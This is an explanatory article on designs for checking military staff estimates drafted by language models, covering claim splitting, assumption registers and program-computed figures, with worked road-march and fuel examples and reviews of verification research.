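# Making language-model staff estimates easier to check: separate claims, stated assumptions and computed figures

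## What a staff estimate contains and what it takes to check one

A staff estimate is an assessment that one section of a military headquarters writes to help its commander decide what to do next. It sets out the facts the section has, the assumptions it has had to make, its calculations and its conclusions. Any sizeable unit has a staff with separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, and each section assesses the same operation within its own area. The logistics section, for instance, works out whether the unit has the fuel and transport for a plan and tells the commander whether it can support the plan.

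Some staffs have begun to draft estimates with language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants. Someone then has to check whether each draft is right, which takes time and effort. Three designs aim to reduce that work: splitting the text into separate claims, listing the assumptions and standard rates it rests on, and having a spreadsheet or program calculate the numbers. But a layout that makes a draft quicker to check might also make a wrong draft easier to believe, and only evidence can show which effect is larger.

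### What doctrine asks for

The US armed forces publish much of their doctrine, the official guidance on how they plan and fight. Three documents cover estimates: Army Doctrine Publication (ADP) 5-0, the Army's general account of how operations run; Field Manual (FM) 5-0, which the Army presented in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* as its dedicated planning manual; and Joint Publication (JP) 5-0, which guides planning across the services.

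The Army's term is "running estimate". ADP 5-0, in the 2019 edition that Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues quote in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, defines it as "the continuous assessment of the current situation". The assessment has two purposes: to determine whether the present operation is going as the commander intended, and whether the unit can support the operations it has planned next. FM 5-0 (2022) has a list of what belongs in one:

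- facts
- assumptions
- the location, activity and combat power of friendly units, down to two levels below the headquarters
- enemy activities and capabilities
- civil considerations
- conclusions and recommendations, with the risk attached to each

The manual's template also shows that the estimate is meant to help the commander choose a plan. After describing the situation and restating the mission, the section lists the courses of action, which are the alternative plans that the staff has played through against a likely enemy response. It evaluates and ranks these plans by criteria that all the sections share, then recommends the one it can best support. Once the commander has chosen and the operation is under way, the same estimate helps the commander judge whether to stay with that plan.

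A staff estimate is supposed to change as the situation does. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), an essay for army officers, criticizes the many staffs that put their estimates away after mission analysis, an early step of planning in which the staff works out what its orders require. Villanueva and colleagues think that even one or two updates a day are too few for large-scale combat. Checking therefore has to be repeated. When a fuel figure changes at noon, every conclusion that depends on it needs another look.

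The same paper finds that staffs bury commanders in raw data and leave the conclusions until last, and it argues for the reverse order. If 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, for example, the commander needs the nine. The staff should not brief the rest by default, but must be able to show its work when asked, so that others can verify the analysis and calculations. On this view, the commander needs a short estimate and the checker needs the detail behind it. Claim lists, assumption lists and spreadsheets all add material for the checker, so they belong in a supporting layer beneath the briefing.

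Doctrine does not prevent adding such a layer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes joint doctrine as official advice and puts the commander's judgment first. For Villanueva and colleagues, the format matters little as long as the conclusions reach the commander.

### Facts, assumptions and planning factors

Joint doctrine distinguishes facts from assumptions by what the staff knows, not by how confident a sentence sounds. JP 5-0, as quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified location of a unit. An assumption is a supposition about the present situation or the future course of events that planners take as true because they lack the facts. "The bridge is standing" is a fact if a patrol reported it this morning and an assumption if nobody has looked since last week.

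Under the JP 5-0 tests, which Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* sets out for joint planners, an assumption must also be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. It should follow from what the staff already knows and be likely enough to build on, and planning should stall without it. Assuming that the enemy will not react is unrealistic. Assuming that a distant port will have good weather is not essential if no plan uses the port.

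Staffs already have reason to write their assumptions down. Commanders need assumptions to finish an estimate and choose a course of action, and staffs need to understand how an unresolved assumption could affect the operation. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a page from a planning course, tells officers to record each assumption so that they can track it until events confirm or disprove it. It also tells them to send their assumptions to the higher headquarters where possible, so that its commander understands the risk the subordinate is accepting. Requiring a language model to list its assumptions extends this practice to the estimates it drafts.

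A planning factor is a standard rate that staffs use in calculations, such as kilometres marched per hour, litres of fuel per truck or tonnes of supplies per day. Some rates come from experience with equipment, others from the study of past battles. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes work by Christopher Lawrence, who drew on a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 to defend the use of force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, is wary of how staffs use such numbers, because morale, surprise and leadership also affect the result and are hard to measure. A planning factor may be a well-established average, but staffs who use it assume that it will hold tonight, on this road, with these drivers, and they seldom write that assumption out.

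### Five jobs for the checker

Take an invented case. A commander wants sixty trucks at a river crossing 120 km away by 0330, to pick up a unit and bring it back. The logistics officer asks a language model for a draft and gets this:

> Sixty trucks will leave at 2200 and drive the 120 km to the crossing at 20 km per hour, arriving at 0300, half an hour before the deadline. The route is open. Each truck will burn 50 litres, so the move needs 3,000 litres, and 3,500 are on hand. The move is supportable with low risk.

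A language model builds such a paragraph one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token it could add, and the software picks one and appends it. The model produces "0300" the same way it produces "river". Training on vast amounts of text makes the likely continuation very often the true one, and large models have also learned a good deal of arithmetic. Many write out their working before they answer, or pass a calculation to a program. The strongest models of 2026 would seldom get a six-hour drive wrong. But the finished sentence looks the same whether a program divided the distance by the speed or the model generated a time that fitted the paragraph. Asking the model for its working afterwards does not show which happened, because it generates the explanation in the same way, and the explanation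 may not match how it produced the figure. The checker therefore has to redo the calculation. Checking the draft above involves five tasks.

1. Find the statements. The opening sentence alone contains the number of trucks, the departure time, the distance, the speed, the arrival time and the margin. Any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.
2. Trace the sources. The 3,500 litres might come from this evening's fuel log, from last week's, or from no record at all.
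3. Recover the unstated assumptions. The arrival time supposes that the column never halts, that it can hold 20 km per hour in the dark, and that the last truck arrives with the first. "The route is open" has the grammar of a fact, but it is an assumption unless someone has driven the road or seen it.
4. Redo the arithmetic. Sixty trucks at 50 litres do need 3,000 litres. But 120 km at 20 km per hour takes six hours, so the trucks arrive at 0400, half an hour late.
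5. Look for what is missing. The trucks have to come back. At the same rate the round trip takes 6,000 litres, and the unit is 2,500 short unless there is fuel at the crossing.

The last of these is the hardest to catch. Every fuel figure in the draft is correct, so a careful checker working line by line can approve them all and still send sixty trucks on a journey from which they cannot return. To find the gap, the checker has to consider what the mission needs, and the wording of the draft does not prompt that.

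Tracing sources can also matter more than checking the arithmetic. Gallitelli gives the example of the body count, the tally of enemy dead that the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the enemy's losses and played down their own to please their superiors. Re-adding the figures at headquarters would not have revealed this, because they were already false when the units reported them. Even an honest count would have been a poor guide to the Viet Cong's determination to go on fighting. Gallitelli cites General Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

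Each design is meant to make particular parts of checking easier. Splitting the draft into separate claims is meant to help the checker find statements faster, and trace their sources faster if every claim cites its own. With a list of assumptions and planning factors, the checker would not have to infer the ones the model lists. A spreadsheet or program replaces hand arithmetic with a formula the checker can inspect, though someone still has to ask whether the inputs are true and the formula fits the question. None of the designs directly addresses omissions. A list might make a gap easier to spot, since a reader who sees "fuel, outward journey" may think of the return, but it might equally look complete and discourage the reader from looking for gaps.

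### Time, detection and trust

Studies that test such designs measure three different outcomes, and readers can easily mistake an improvement in one for an improvement in another. Checking time is how long a person needs to reach a verdict. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker recognises as wrong, and each one the checker fails to recognise is a missed error. Trust is how far people rely on the output, and researchers measure it either with questionnaires or by counting how often people accept the output. High trust is not a problem when the output is right, but accepting a wrong output is over-reliance.

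The three can move in different directions. Suppose officers check 100 draft estimates as ordinary prose, and 20 of the drafts are wrong. A comparable group of officers then checks the same 100 in a new layout. The figures are invented:

| | Prose | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per estimate | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong estimates caught (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Missed errors | 8 | 12 |
| Correct estimates rejected (false alarms, of 80) | 16 | 4 |
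| Estimates accepted | 72 | 88 |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 76 | 84 |

The new layout does better on most of these measures, but 50 percent more wrong estimates have reached the commander. The officers spend 40 percent less time on each draft, accept more drafts, and reach more right verdicts. However, their detection rate has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. The number of right verdicts rose only because the officers raised twelve fewer false alarms, which outweighed the four additional errors they missed.

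Leaving aside the minutes saved, the new layout is better only if a missed error does less than three times the harm of a false alarm. That might be true in many offices. In the truck case, a false alarm means an officer has to redo some calculations, while a missed error leaves a column at a river without the fuel to get home.

The problem remains as models improve. When fewer drafts are wrong, the share of correct verdicts depends more on how officers treat the correct drafts, so a layout that merely encourages acceptance will score well on that measure. An experiment can reveal this only if its designers know which drafts are wrong, often because they inserted the errors themselves, and report how many of those the checkers caught.

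## Writing an estimate as separate claims and stated assumptions

The sixty-truck draft contained a mistake in its arithmetic, which a checker with a pencil could find. Separate claims and stated assumptions matter more when the sums are right and the trouble lies in what went into them. Take a second invented case. A unit has orders to move 120 vehicles 90 km to a new position overnight. The column leaves at 2000, and the last vehicle must arrive by 0200. A language model drafts this:

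> The column of 120 vehicles will leave at 2000 and cover the 90 km at 30 km/h, with 20 vehicles to each kilometre of road. It will move in six groups with five-minute gaps between them and make one 15-minute halt. The last vehicle will arrive 3 hours 52 minutes after the first one leaves, at 2352, well before the 0200 deadline. The move is feasible with low risk.

The same estimate can be written as a numbered list, in which each claim has a label for its type, a source, and the numbers of the claims it depends on. The label "calculation" means a figure that follows from other claims by arithmetic, and "judgement" means a conclusion that someone has to weigh.

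| No. | Claim | Kind | Source | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The column has 120 vehicles. | Fact | Vehicle return, 1600 today | – |
| 2 | The route is 90 km long. | Fact | Map measurement | – |
| 3 | The column has orders to leave at 2000. | Fact | Brigade order | – |
| 4 | The last vehicle must arrive by 0200. | Fact | Brigade order | – |
| 5 | The column has six groups. | Fact | Movement plan | – |
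| 6 | The column drives at 30 km/h. | Planning factor | Unit's standing procedures | 10 |
| 7 | Each kilometre of road holds 20 vehicles. | Planning factor | Unit's standing procedures | – |
| 8 | The groups are five minutes apart. | Planning factor | Unit's standing procedures | – |
| 9 | One 15-minute halt is enough. | Assumption | Movement plan | – |
| 10 | The column can keep up 30 km/h in the dark. | Assumption | None | – |
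| 11 | The move takes 3 h 52 min, from first departure to last arrival. | Calculation | – | 1, 2, 5–9 |
| 12 | The last vehicle arrives at 2352. | Calculation | – | 3, 11 |
| 13 | The move is feasible with low risk. | Judgement | – | 4, 12 |

The labels show a checker how to check each line. Claim 1 can be checked against the vehicle return and claim 11 can be recalculated, but claim 13 needs someone who has moved a column at night. An estimate can often cite an official table for its planning factors. For example, the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) includes planning speeds for unopposed movement and the time columns need to pass a point.

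The last column of the table shows which claims to recheck when the situation changes. If brigade brings the deadline forward to 0100, only claim 13 needs rechecking. If four vehicles break down, claims 1, 11, 12 and 13 need rechecking. A checker who has only the paragraph must work this out again at every update.

Claim 10 appears nowhere in the paragraph. A program that only splits text into statements will return "the column drives at 30 km/h" but not the assumptions behind it. Someone still has to work out what must be true for that figure to hold tonight, or instruct the model to do so. Finding assumptions is a separate task from splitting text, and most of the research concerns splitting.

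### From a paragraph to claims

Much of that research builds on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a method for grading the accuracy of model-written biographies. The sentence proved too large a unit to grade. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces, so a single verdict on such a sentence is either too harsh or too vague. The method therefore grades each "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The opening sentence of the column draft contains five: the number of vehicles, the departure time, the distance, the speed and the spacing.

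Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, starting from a split proposed by a language model. Other annotators then checked each relevant fact against Wikipedia. The FActScore is the percentage of facts that were supported. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. The procedure is still used, though those systems are long out of date.

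In Min and colleagues' study, a biography yielded between 26 and 41 facts on average, and checking it cost about four dollars in wages. Splitting a text into facts doesn't by itself reduce the looking-up, and it increases the number of verdicts someone has to give. Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each fact is true. Its best versions came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system but were less dependable on single facts. An officer needs dependable verdicts on single facts, because an accurate average over a hundred estimates doesn't help decide whether tonight's column will arrive.

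The score also measures whether a chosen source supports the claims, not whether they are true. The 1600 vehicle return supports "120 vehicles" even if four have broken down since.

Finally, every fact counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps this rule. If the speed is the only wrong claim of the thirteen and a checker confirms the other twelve against their sources, the column draft scores 92 percent, the same score it would get if only the number of groups were wrong.

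Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Suppose an estimate says "the column drives at 30 km/h at night", but the unit's standing procedures give 30 km/h as a daylight speed. If splitting drops "at night", a checker will find the figure in the procedures and approve it, even though they don't support that speed at night. Earlier researchers tested for missing context by asking people whether a claim was understandable on its own, which is subjective. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) instead write a second version of the claim with all the available context restored, search for evidence on both versions, and count the missing context as important if the verdict changes.

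Their own extraction program, Claimify, uses a language model in three stages after cutting the text into sentences:

1. Selection. The model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims opinion out of the others.
2. Disambiguation. It looks for wording with more than one possible reading, and settles on one only if readers who had the surrounding text would probably agree on it.
3. Decomposition. It breaks each remaining sentence into claims that stand alone, and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets, so that a reader can tell the inference from the original wording.

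The second stage would need to establish whether the 30 km/h in the column draft is a speed or a rate of march. *Movement*, the road-march appendix of an older US Army manual, defines "speed" as how fast a vehicle is moving at a given moment and "rate of march" as an average that includes short halts. The draft adds a halt separately, so its sum is right if 30 km/h is a speed. If it is a rate of march, the draft has counted the halt twice and the move takes 3 h 37 min.

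When Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguity, it excludes the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. That is sensible for checking web answers, where the alternative is to test a claim nobody made. In an estimate, it would remove the sentence an officer ought to query. The selection stage has a similar drawback, because it would remove "the move is feasible with low risk" as an opinion, although the commander acts on that line. A version for staffs would have to keep such sentences and label them, as the table does with claim 13.

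Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and three other claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Ninety-nine percent of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, and they captured about 88 percent of its verifiable details. VeriScore produced 7,420 claims, Claimify 12,406 and DnD 27,717, though 11 percent of DnD's claims did not follow from the text. Splitting has no natural stopping point, since even "California has banned plastic bags" contains the claim that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore leave how finely to split a text out of their criteria. For a staff, it is probably practical to stop at the smallest statement that has its own source or could be wrong by itself.

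### Linking claims to sources

Once the claims stand alone, each needs a source and a verdict. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about cancer treatment in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. Their setting resembles a headquarters in that the authority is a fixed set of documents. They cut clinical guidelines for prostate and breast cancer into short overlapping passages and stored them in a database. A model answers a question using the seven most relevant passages, then splits its answer into atomic facts, typically seven. The software searches the database again for each fact, and the model marks the fact true or false based on the passages retrieved. The model rewrites false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds, then rewrites the whole answer.

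Searching afresh for each fact gave better results than reusing the passages that had produced the answer. The column case shows why. A model that wrote "30 km/h" after reading the daylight table will confirm that figure if it checks it against the same table, whereas a search for "speed at night" may find a different page.

Physicians and a medically trained scientist then judged the verdicts. On the 50 questions that Vladika and colleagues had used to tune the system, it caught 78 percent of the false facts. On new material it caught 47 percent in a second set of cancer questions, 44 percent in real patient cases from a hospital tumour board, and 52 percent in neurology questions. It seldom marked a true fact false, so a fact marked false deserved attention, but it marked about half the false facts in the new material as true. These rates describe only the software's performance, because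 the experts graded its verdicts and did not use the lists to check answers themselves.

The final answers improved in 40 percent of the tumour-board cases and got worse in 6 percent. On the simpler new sets, the gains were 10 and 12 percent. Answers improved most on the hardest questions, which had the most facts to combine, and this is mildly encouraging for staff work. The process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone. That hardly matters for one estimate, but it might for a headquarters that updates dozens all day on its own computers.

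Each fact also links to a guideline passage so that a reader can check the evidence. GPT-4o's first choice of passage was right in 75 percent of cases, and its top three included the right one in 92 percent, so a link can lead to the wrong passage. The presence of a link is also little evidence that a claim is supported. When Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0 percent of the supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6 percent of the unsupported ones. Links therefore help only if the checker opens the source.

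The cancer researchers largely avoided the problem of conflicting sources because guidelines change slowly. A staff's vehicle returns and fuel logs change by the hour, and two of them may disagree. Min and colleagues assume that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict. In a headquarters, each source entry therefore needs a time as well as a name, which is why claim 1 cites the 1600 return.

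### The assumption register

Claims 9 and 10 have no record to check against, because they concern the coming night. An assumption register is a table for claims of this kind that lists the basis for each assumption, what would show it to be false, and how much the answer would change if it were false.

Marshall, a retired Army National Guard general, proposed a fuller version in 2011. He complained that doctrine required assumptions to be valid but gave staffs no method for deciding whether they were. His matrix rates each assumption by how probable it is, how badly the plan suffers without it, and how sensitive the outcome is to a small change in it. It also records how soon the staff needs an answer and how much of the answer it already has. The matrix ties each assumption to a decision and to the information that would settle it, so that someone looks for that information. If the outcome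 is at least somewhat sensitive to an assumption, Marshall wants a branch plan, an alternative that is ready if the assumption fails.

For the column a simpler register will do:

| Assumption | Basis | What would show it false | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The column can keep up 30 km/h in the dark. | Standing procedures, daylight figure | An order to drive without lights; a late first group at a checkpoint | At 16 km/h, 2 h 48 min later |
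| One 15-minute halt is enough. | Movement plan | An order for another halt | 15 min later for each extra halt |
| The groups stay five minutes apart. | Standing procedures | Reports from traffic posts | At ten minutes apart, 25 min later |
| Drivers keep to 20 vehicles per kilometre. | Standing procedures | Reports from traffic posts | At ten per kilometre, 12 min later |

The bottom two rows were planning factors in the claim list. They also belong here because applying a standard rate to tonight is still a guess.

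Only the effect column takes work to fill in, and speed is a good example. A convoy without lights must drive at about 16 km/h or slower. Of the original 3 h 52 min, 40 minutes are for the gaps and the halt, which don't depend on speed. The other 192 minutes are driving time for 96 km, which is 90 km of road plus the 6 km length of the column, since the last vehicle has to arrive too. At 16 km/h, 96 km takes 360 minutes. Adding the 40 minutes gives 6 h 40 min, so the last vehicle arrives at 0240, forty minutes late.

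The other three assumptions carry much less risk. If they all failed together in the way the table describes, the column would lose 52 minutes and still arrive more than an hour early. The staff can also work back from the deadline to find the speed the column needs. The order allows six hours, and taking off the fixed 40 minutes leaves 320 for the 96 km, which requires 18 km/h. At 24 km/h, the daylight speed in the worked example in *Movement*, the column makes the deadline with 80 minutes to spare. The staff therefore needs to know only whether the column can hold 18 km/h, which depends almost entirely on whether the drivers may use their lights. A commander can settle that by asking the brigade.

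### The rule for intelligence analysts

US intelligence analysts already work under a written requirement of this sort, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It is issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. National Intelligence University traces the directive to two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which searchers later failed to find. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of how well intelligence reports were reasoned, and a 2007 directive set standards to meet that requirement. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) replaced the 2007 directive and, with small amendments, remains the basis of the current text.

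One of its nine "tradecraft" standards requires analysts to distinguish the intelligence information they used from their own assumptions and judgements. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Judgements are conclusions based on the information, the analysis and the assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of the argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgement. The columns of the register above cover nearly the same items.

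By that definition, the 30 km/h in claim 6 is an assumption, whichever manual it comes from. The directive has no separate label for planning factors. Staffs have good reason to keep one because it points the checker to a table, but the risk is that a number with an official source looks settled. Making claim 6 depend on claim 10 is one way to keep the doubt visible.

The directive also limits how analysts may express likelihood. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. "Low risk", as in claim 13, has no such range, and two officers may read it differently. An analyst following ODNI might write that the last vehicle is very likely to arrive by 0200, provided the column can drive with lights, and that an order to drive without them would reverse the conclusion. That sentence is longer than the model's, but it gives the checker a specific claim to dispute. The directive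 binds only the intelligence community, but a battalion's logistics section could adopt the same rule.

### What a correct list can leave out

Suppose a bridge 60 km along the route cannot carry the unit's heaviest vehicles. The first ten claims can all be true, the speed can hold and the arithmetic can be correct, but part of the column will still be on the wrong side of the river at 0200, so claims 11 to 13 will be false. As with the sixty trucks' return fuel, nothing in the list would lead a checker to notice the omission.

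Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their score measures precision, the share of stated facts that the source supports, but not recall, the share of relevant facts that the text includes. In their example, a model's biography of Mary I of England describes how she lost her place in the line of succession when her father annulled his marriage to her mother, but not how she regained it and became queen. A reader could confirm every statement without noticing that this central event was missing.

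Checking each claim does not reliably fill in missing facts. Vladika and colleagues had another model grade answers for completeness before and after their procedure. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 93 to 92 out of 100. The score of MedGemma, a smaller medical model whose answers started out less complete, rose from 81 to 86. The procedure corrects false statements but has no step that looks for missing facts, so it adds them only by chance during rewriting.

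Some omissions are harmless. *Movement* adds a minute to a column's passing time for every 25 vehicles, and another minute for a large enough remainder, which would make the 120-vehicle move five minutes longer. The draft leaves this out, but five minutes doesn't matter when there are two hours to spare. The claim list includes neither this allowance nor the bridge, so a checker has to work out which omission matters.

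Assumption lists have the same problem, but it is easier to miss. A model asked for its assumptions might say that the weather will stay dry, that no vehicle will block the road, that the drivers will have rested and that the groups will keep their distance. These assumptions are all reasonable and the list looks careful, but it does not mention lights.

Planners can also be tempted to list every assumption, and Small Wars Journal warns joint planners that they end up with endless lists unless they drop the assumptions that planning can do without. The sensitivity calculation is a good way to shorten the list. The planner changes each assumption to a bad but believable value and drops it if the conclusion still holds. Only the speed assumption then stays in the column's register. This method works only on assumptions that somebody has already written down.

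To find the others, a checker has to start from the mission. Marshall suggests going through the commander's intent, the coming decisions and the key tasks, and asking under what conditions the unit will have to carry out each task. In his example, a force evacuating civilians from a foreign country is to collect them at designated points. The unstated assumption is that people can reach those points. If they cannot, the force may have to go and fetch them, which is a different operation. Asking the same question about the column brings up the enemy, the dark and the lights within a minute or two, and would bring up the bridge if the officer went on to ask what the road has to carry. When planners are unsure what would happen if an assumption failed, Marshall suggests turning to the headquarters' red team, whose job is to challenge the plan.

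## Taking the figures from spreadsheets or code

In the third design, software does the arithmetic behind two entries in the column's claim list, the 3 h 52 min and the arrival at 2352. The language model writes a short program or a set of spreadsheet formulas. An interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, runs them, and the result goes back into the text. The checker can read the calculation and rerun it whenever an input changes.

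### Origins in 2022

In 2022, language models could often plan a calculation correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* ("program-aided language models"; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested a remedy on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. In chain-of-thought prompting, the usual method at the time, a model wrote its working in words and did the arithmetic itself. Gao and colleagues had Codex write the working as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, the share of correct answers rose from 65.6 to 72.0 percent. The researchers also made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. On that version, chain-of-thought prompting got 23.1 percent right and the programs got 61.2 percent.

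The gain came from running the program. When Codex had to write the code and also work out the result itself, it solved only 23.2 percent of the original problems. Code in a draft is therefore weak evidence that the figures are right. The checker also needs a record showing that software ran the code and produced the figure in the text.

In the same month, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported an average gain of about 12 percentage points from the same idea across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. The largest gains, roughly 20 points, were on two financial sets with figures in the millions. Correcting the sums in a worded solution with a calculator helped much less, raising Codex from 63.1 to 65.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 71.6 percent for the program. With the stronger GPT-4, the program's advantage on GSM8K was about five points,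 because the worded method already solved 92 percent, but it was 16 points on one of the financial sets.

Models have improved a lot since, but the division of labour is much the same. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) had three recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answer questions about company filings. The model writes the search queries, copies out each line it will use, chooses a formula and writes the report. Separate software runs the searches and evaluates the formulas. Every stage leaves a log, so a checker can find where a wrong figure entered.

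Running code that a model has written adds a risk, because a program can delete files. To reduce it, Chen and colleagues stopped the programs from loading any extra modules. A headquarters would also have to restrict the programs it runs, or use spreadsheet formulas, which can do less damage.

### The column as a program

The formulas for a road march are public. The Department of the Army's *Transportation Reference Data* (1997), a US field manual for transport planners, gives one for each step. Written as a program for the column of 120 vehicles, they look like this, with the result of each line after the # sign:

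```python
vehicles = 120
distance_km = 90
speed_kmh = 30
vehicles_per_km = 20
groups = 6
gap_min = 5
halt_min = 15

travel_min = distance_km / speed_kmh * 60        # 180
road_space_km = vehicles / vehicles_per_km       # 6
gaps_min = (groups - 1) * gap_min                # 25
passing_min = road_space_km / speed_kmh * 60 + gaps_min   # 12 + 25 = 37
total_min = travel_min + halt_min + passing_min  # 232
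```

The first vehicle drives for three hours and halts for 15 minutes, so it arrives at 2315. The vehicles take up 6 km of road, so at 30 km/h they need 12 minutes to pass any point. Six groups have five gaps between them, which add 25 minutes. The last vehicle arrives 37 minutes after the first, at 2352, so the whole move takes 232 minutes, or 3 h 52 min.

The manual calculates the 37 minutes slightly differently. Its "road space" includes the gaps, so it converts the 25 minutes into 12.5 km of road at 30 km/h, adds the 6 km of vehicles, and calculates how long the total of 18.5 km takes to pass.

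It also helps show whether the draft counts the halt twice, because a rate of march leaves out scheduled rest halts, which planners must add. If the staff has scheduled the halt as a rest, the 15 minutes therefore belong in the sum even when 30 km/h is a rate of march. They are counted twice only if the halt is one of the short periodic ones, which a rate of march already includes. The code does not show which kind of halt it is, because `halt_min = 15` looks the same in both cases.

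### Four errors

Suppose the draft contains one of these four errors:

| Error | Figure in the estimate | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds 180, 15 and 37 minutes and gets 222. | 3 h 42 min | 3 h 52 min |
| The model uses the daylight speed of 30 km/h, but the column must drive without lights at 16 km/h. | 3 h 52 min | 6 h 40 min |
| The calculation leaves out the gaps between groups. | 3 h 27 min | 3 h 52 min |
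| The result is 3:52, and the model copies it into the text as "3.52 hours". | 3 h 31 min | 3 h 52 min |

Software removes the slip in addition. If the interpreter does the sum, the result is 232 every time.

The program shows the wrong speed on its own line but doesn't correct it. A checker who doubts the speed can type 16 and see within seconds that the last vehicle arrives at 0240. Somebody has to doubt it first, because the program also runs without error at 30. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes more generally that an interpreter "faithfully executes a wrong program".

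A program that leaves out the gaps still runs without warning, and no line in it is false, so the error can go unnoticed. The result is wrong because, as *Movement* explains, a sum without gaps describes one continuous column of vehicles. The error does no harm with a deadline of 0200. But if brigade moved the deadline to 2330, the program would show the last vehicle arriving at 2327, and the staff would approve a move that finishes 22 minutes late.

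This error is easier to find if `gap_min = 5` is still among the program's inputs, because the checker can change it to 10 and see that the total stays the same when it should rise by 25 minutes. If the model left out the input as well, the checker has to know that columns march in groups to notice the error.

Chen and colleagues checked 198 answers from their programs that had been marked wrong on one set of financial questions, and nearly all had mistakes in the inputs or the method. In 47 percent, the model had put a wrong value into the program, as with the speed. In 33 percent, the method of calculation was wrong, as with the gaps, and 15 percent had both faults. The other 5 percent were correct answers that the scoring had rejected.

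A staff can guard against errors of method by writing the program once, testing it, and letting the model supply only the inputs. The gaps then can't be left out of an estimate. The 1997 manual advised planners to standardise their variables and to calculate march times with automated programs. But a fixed program fits only the kind of move it was written for, so a march on two routes would need another. Someone must also choose the formula, because Army manuals differ. *Movement* adds extra minutes for long columns and the transportation manual doesn't, so the same column takes 3 h 57 min by the first and 3 h 52 min by the second.

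The copying error happens after the program has finished. 3 h 52 min is 3.87 hours, so writing "3.52 hours" brings the last vehicle in 21 minutes too early. Chen and colleagues met a similar problem in a question about two trains that meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., which is 1:03 p.m. but could easily be misread as 1:05. They gave the program's result back to the model to work out the clock time, but that leaves the model a small piece of arithmetic. It is safer for the program to print "2352" itself. The same confusion can arise in Army practice, since *Movement* rounds some times to whole minutes and others to hundredths of an hour.

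Even if the program prints the right time, the model still has to copy it into a sentence, so something has to check the sentence against the program's output.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposed a way to make that comparison automatic. Solatorio works on data at the World Bank, where the worry is that a model will retrieve an official statistic correctly and then misstate it. The method has four steps:

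1. The data source returns each value in a record. The record has an identifier and states what the value measures, which entity and time it refers to, and its unit.
2. The model writes its answer. Its instructions tell it to put every number from the data inside a tag that carries the record's identifier. Solatorio's term for such a number is a "claim-bound token".
3. Before the text appears on the screen, a verifier in the display software looks up each identifier and compares the number with the record, using a rule that the application has set.
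4. The screen shows a mark beside each number that passes and a warning beside each one that fails. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

In Solatorio's design, every number is treated as unverified until it passes the check. It stays unverified if the model omits the tag, cites a record that doesn't exist or writes a figure that breaks the rule. The display software adds the verification mark, so a model can't change a number's status by typing a tick or the word "verified". SymGen, an earlier method, links phrases in a text to cells in a data table but leaves the reader to compare them.

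For the column, the program could store its result as a record: time from first departure to last arrival, tonight's column, 232 minutes. The verifier converts the number in the text into minutes and applies one of four rules:

| Rule | What passes | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same value | "232 minutes" |
| Rounded | A value that is the same after rounding to a set number of decimals | "3.87 hours", which is 232.2 minutes, when the rule rounds to whole minutes |
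| Alias | A value that is the same in another approved scale | "3.5 thousand litres" for a record of 3,500 litres |
| Tolerance | A value within a set margin, with a word such as "about" | "about 4 hours", with a margin of 5 percent |

"3.52 hours" is 211.2 minutes. It fails the exact rule, the rule that rounds to whole minutes, and the 5 percent margin, so the verifier would put a warning beside it.

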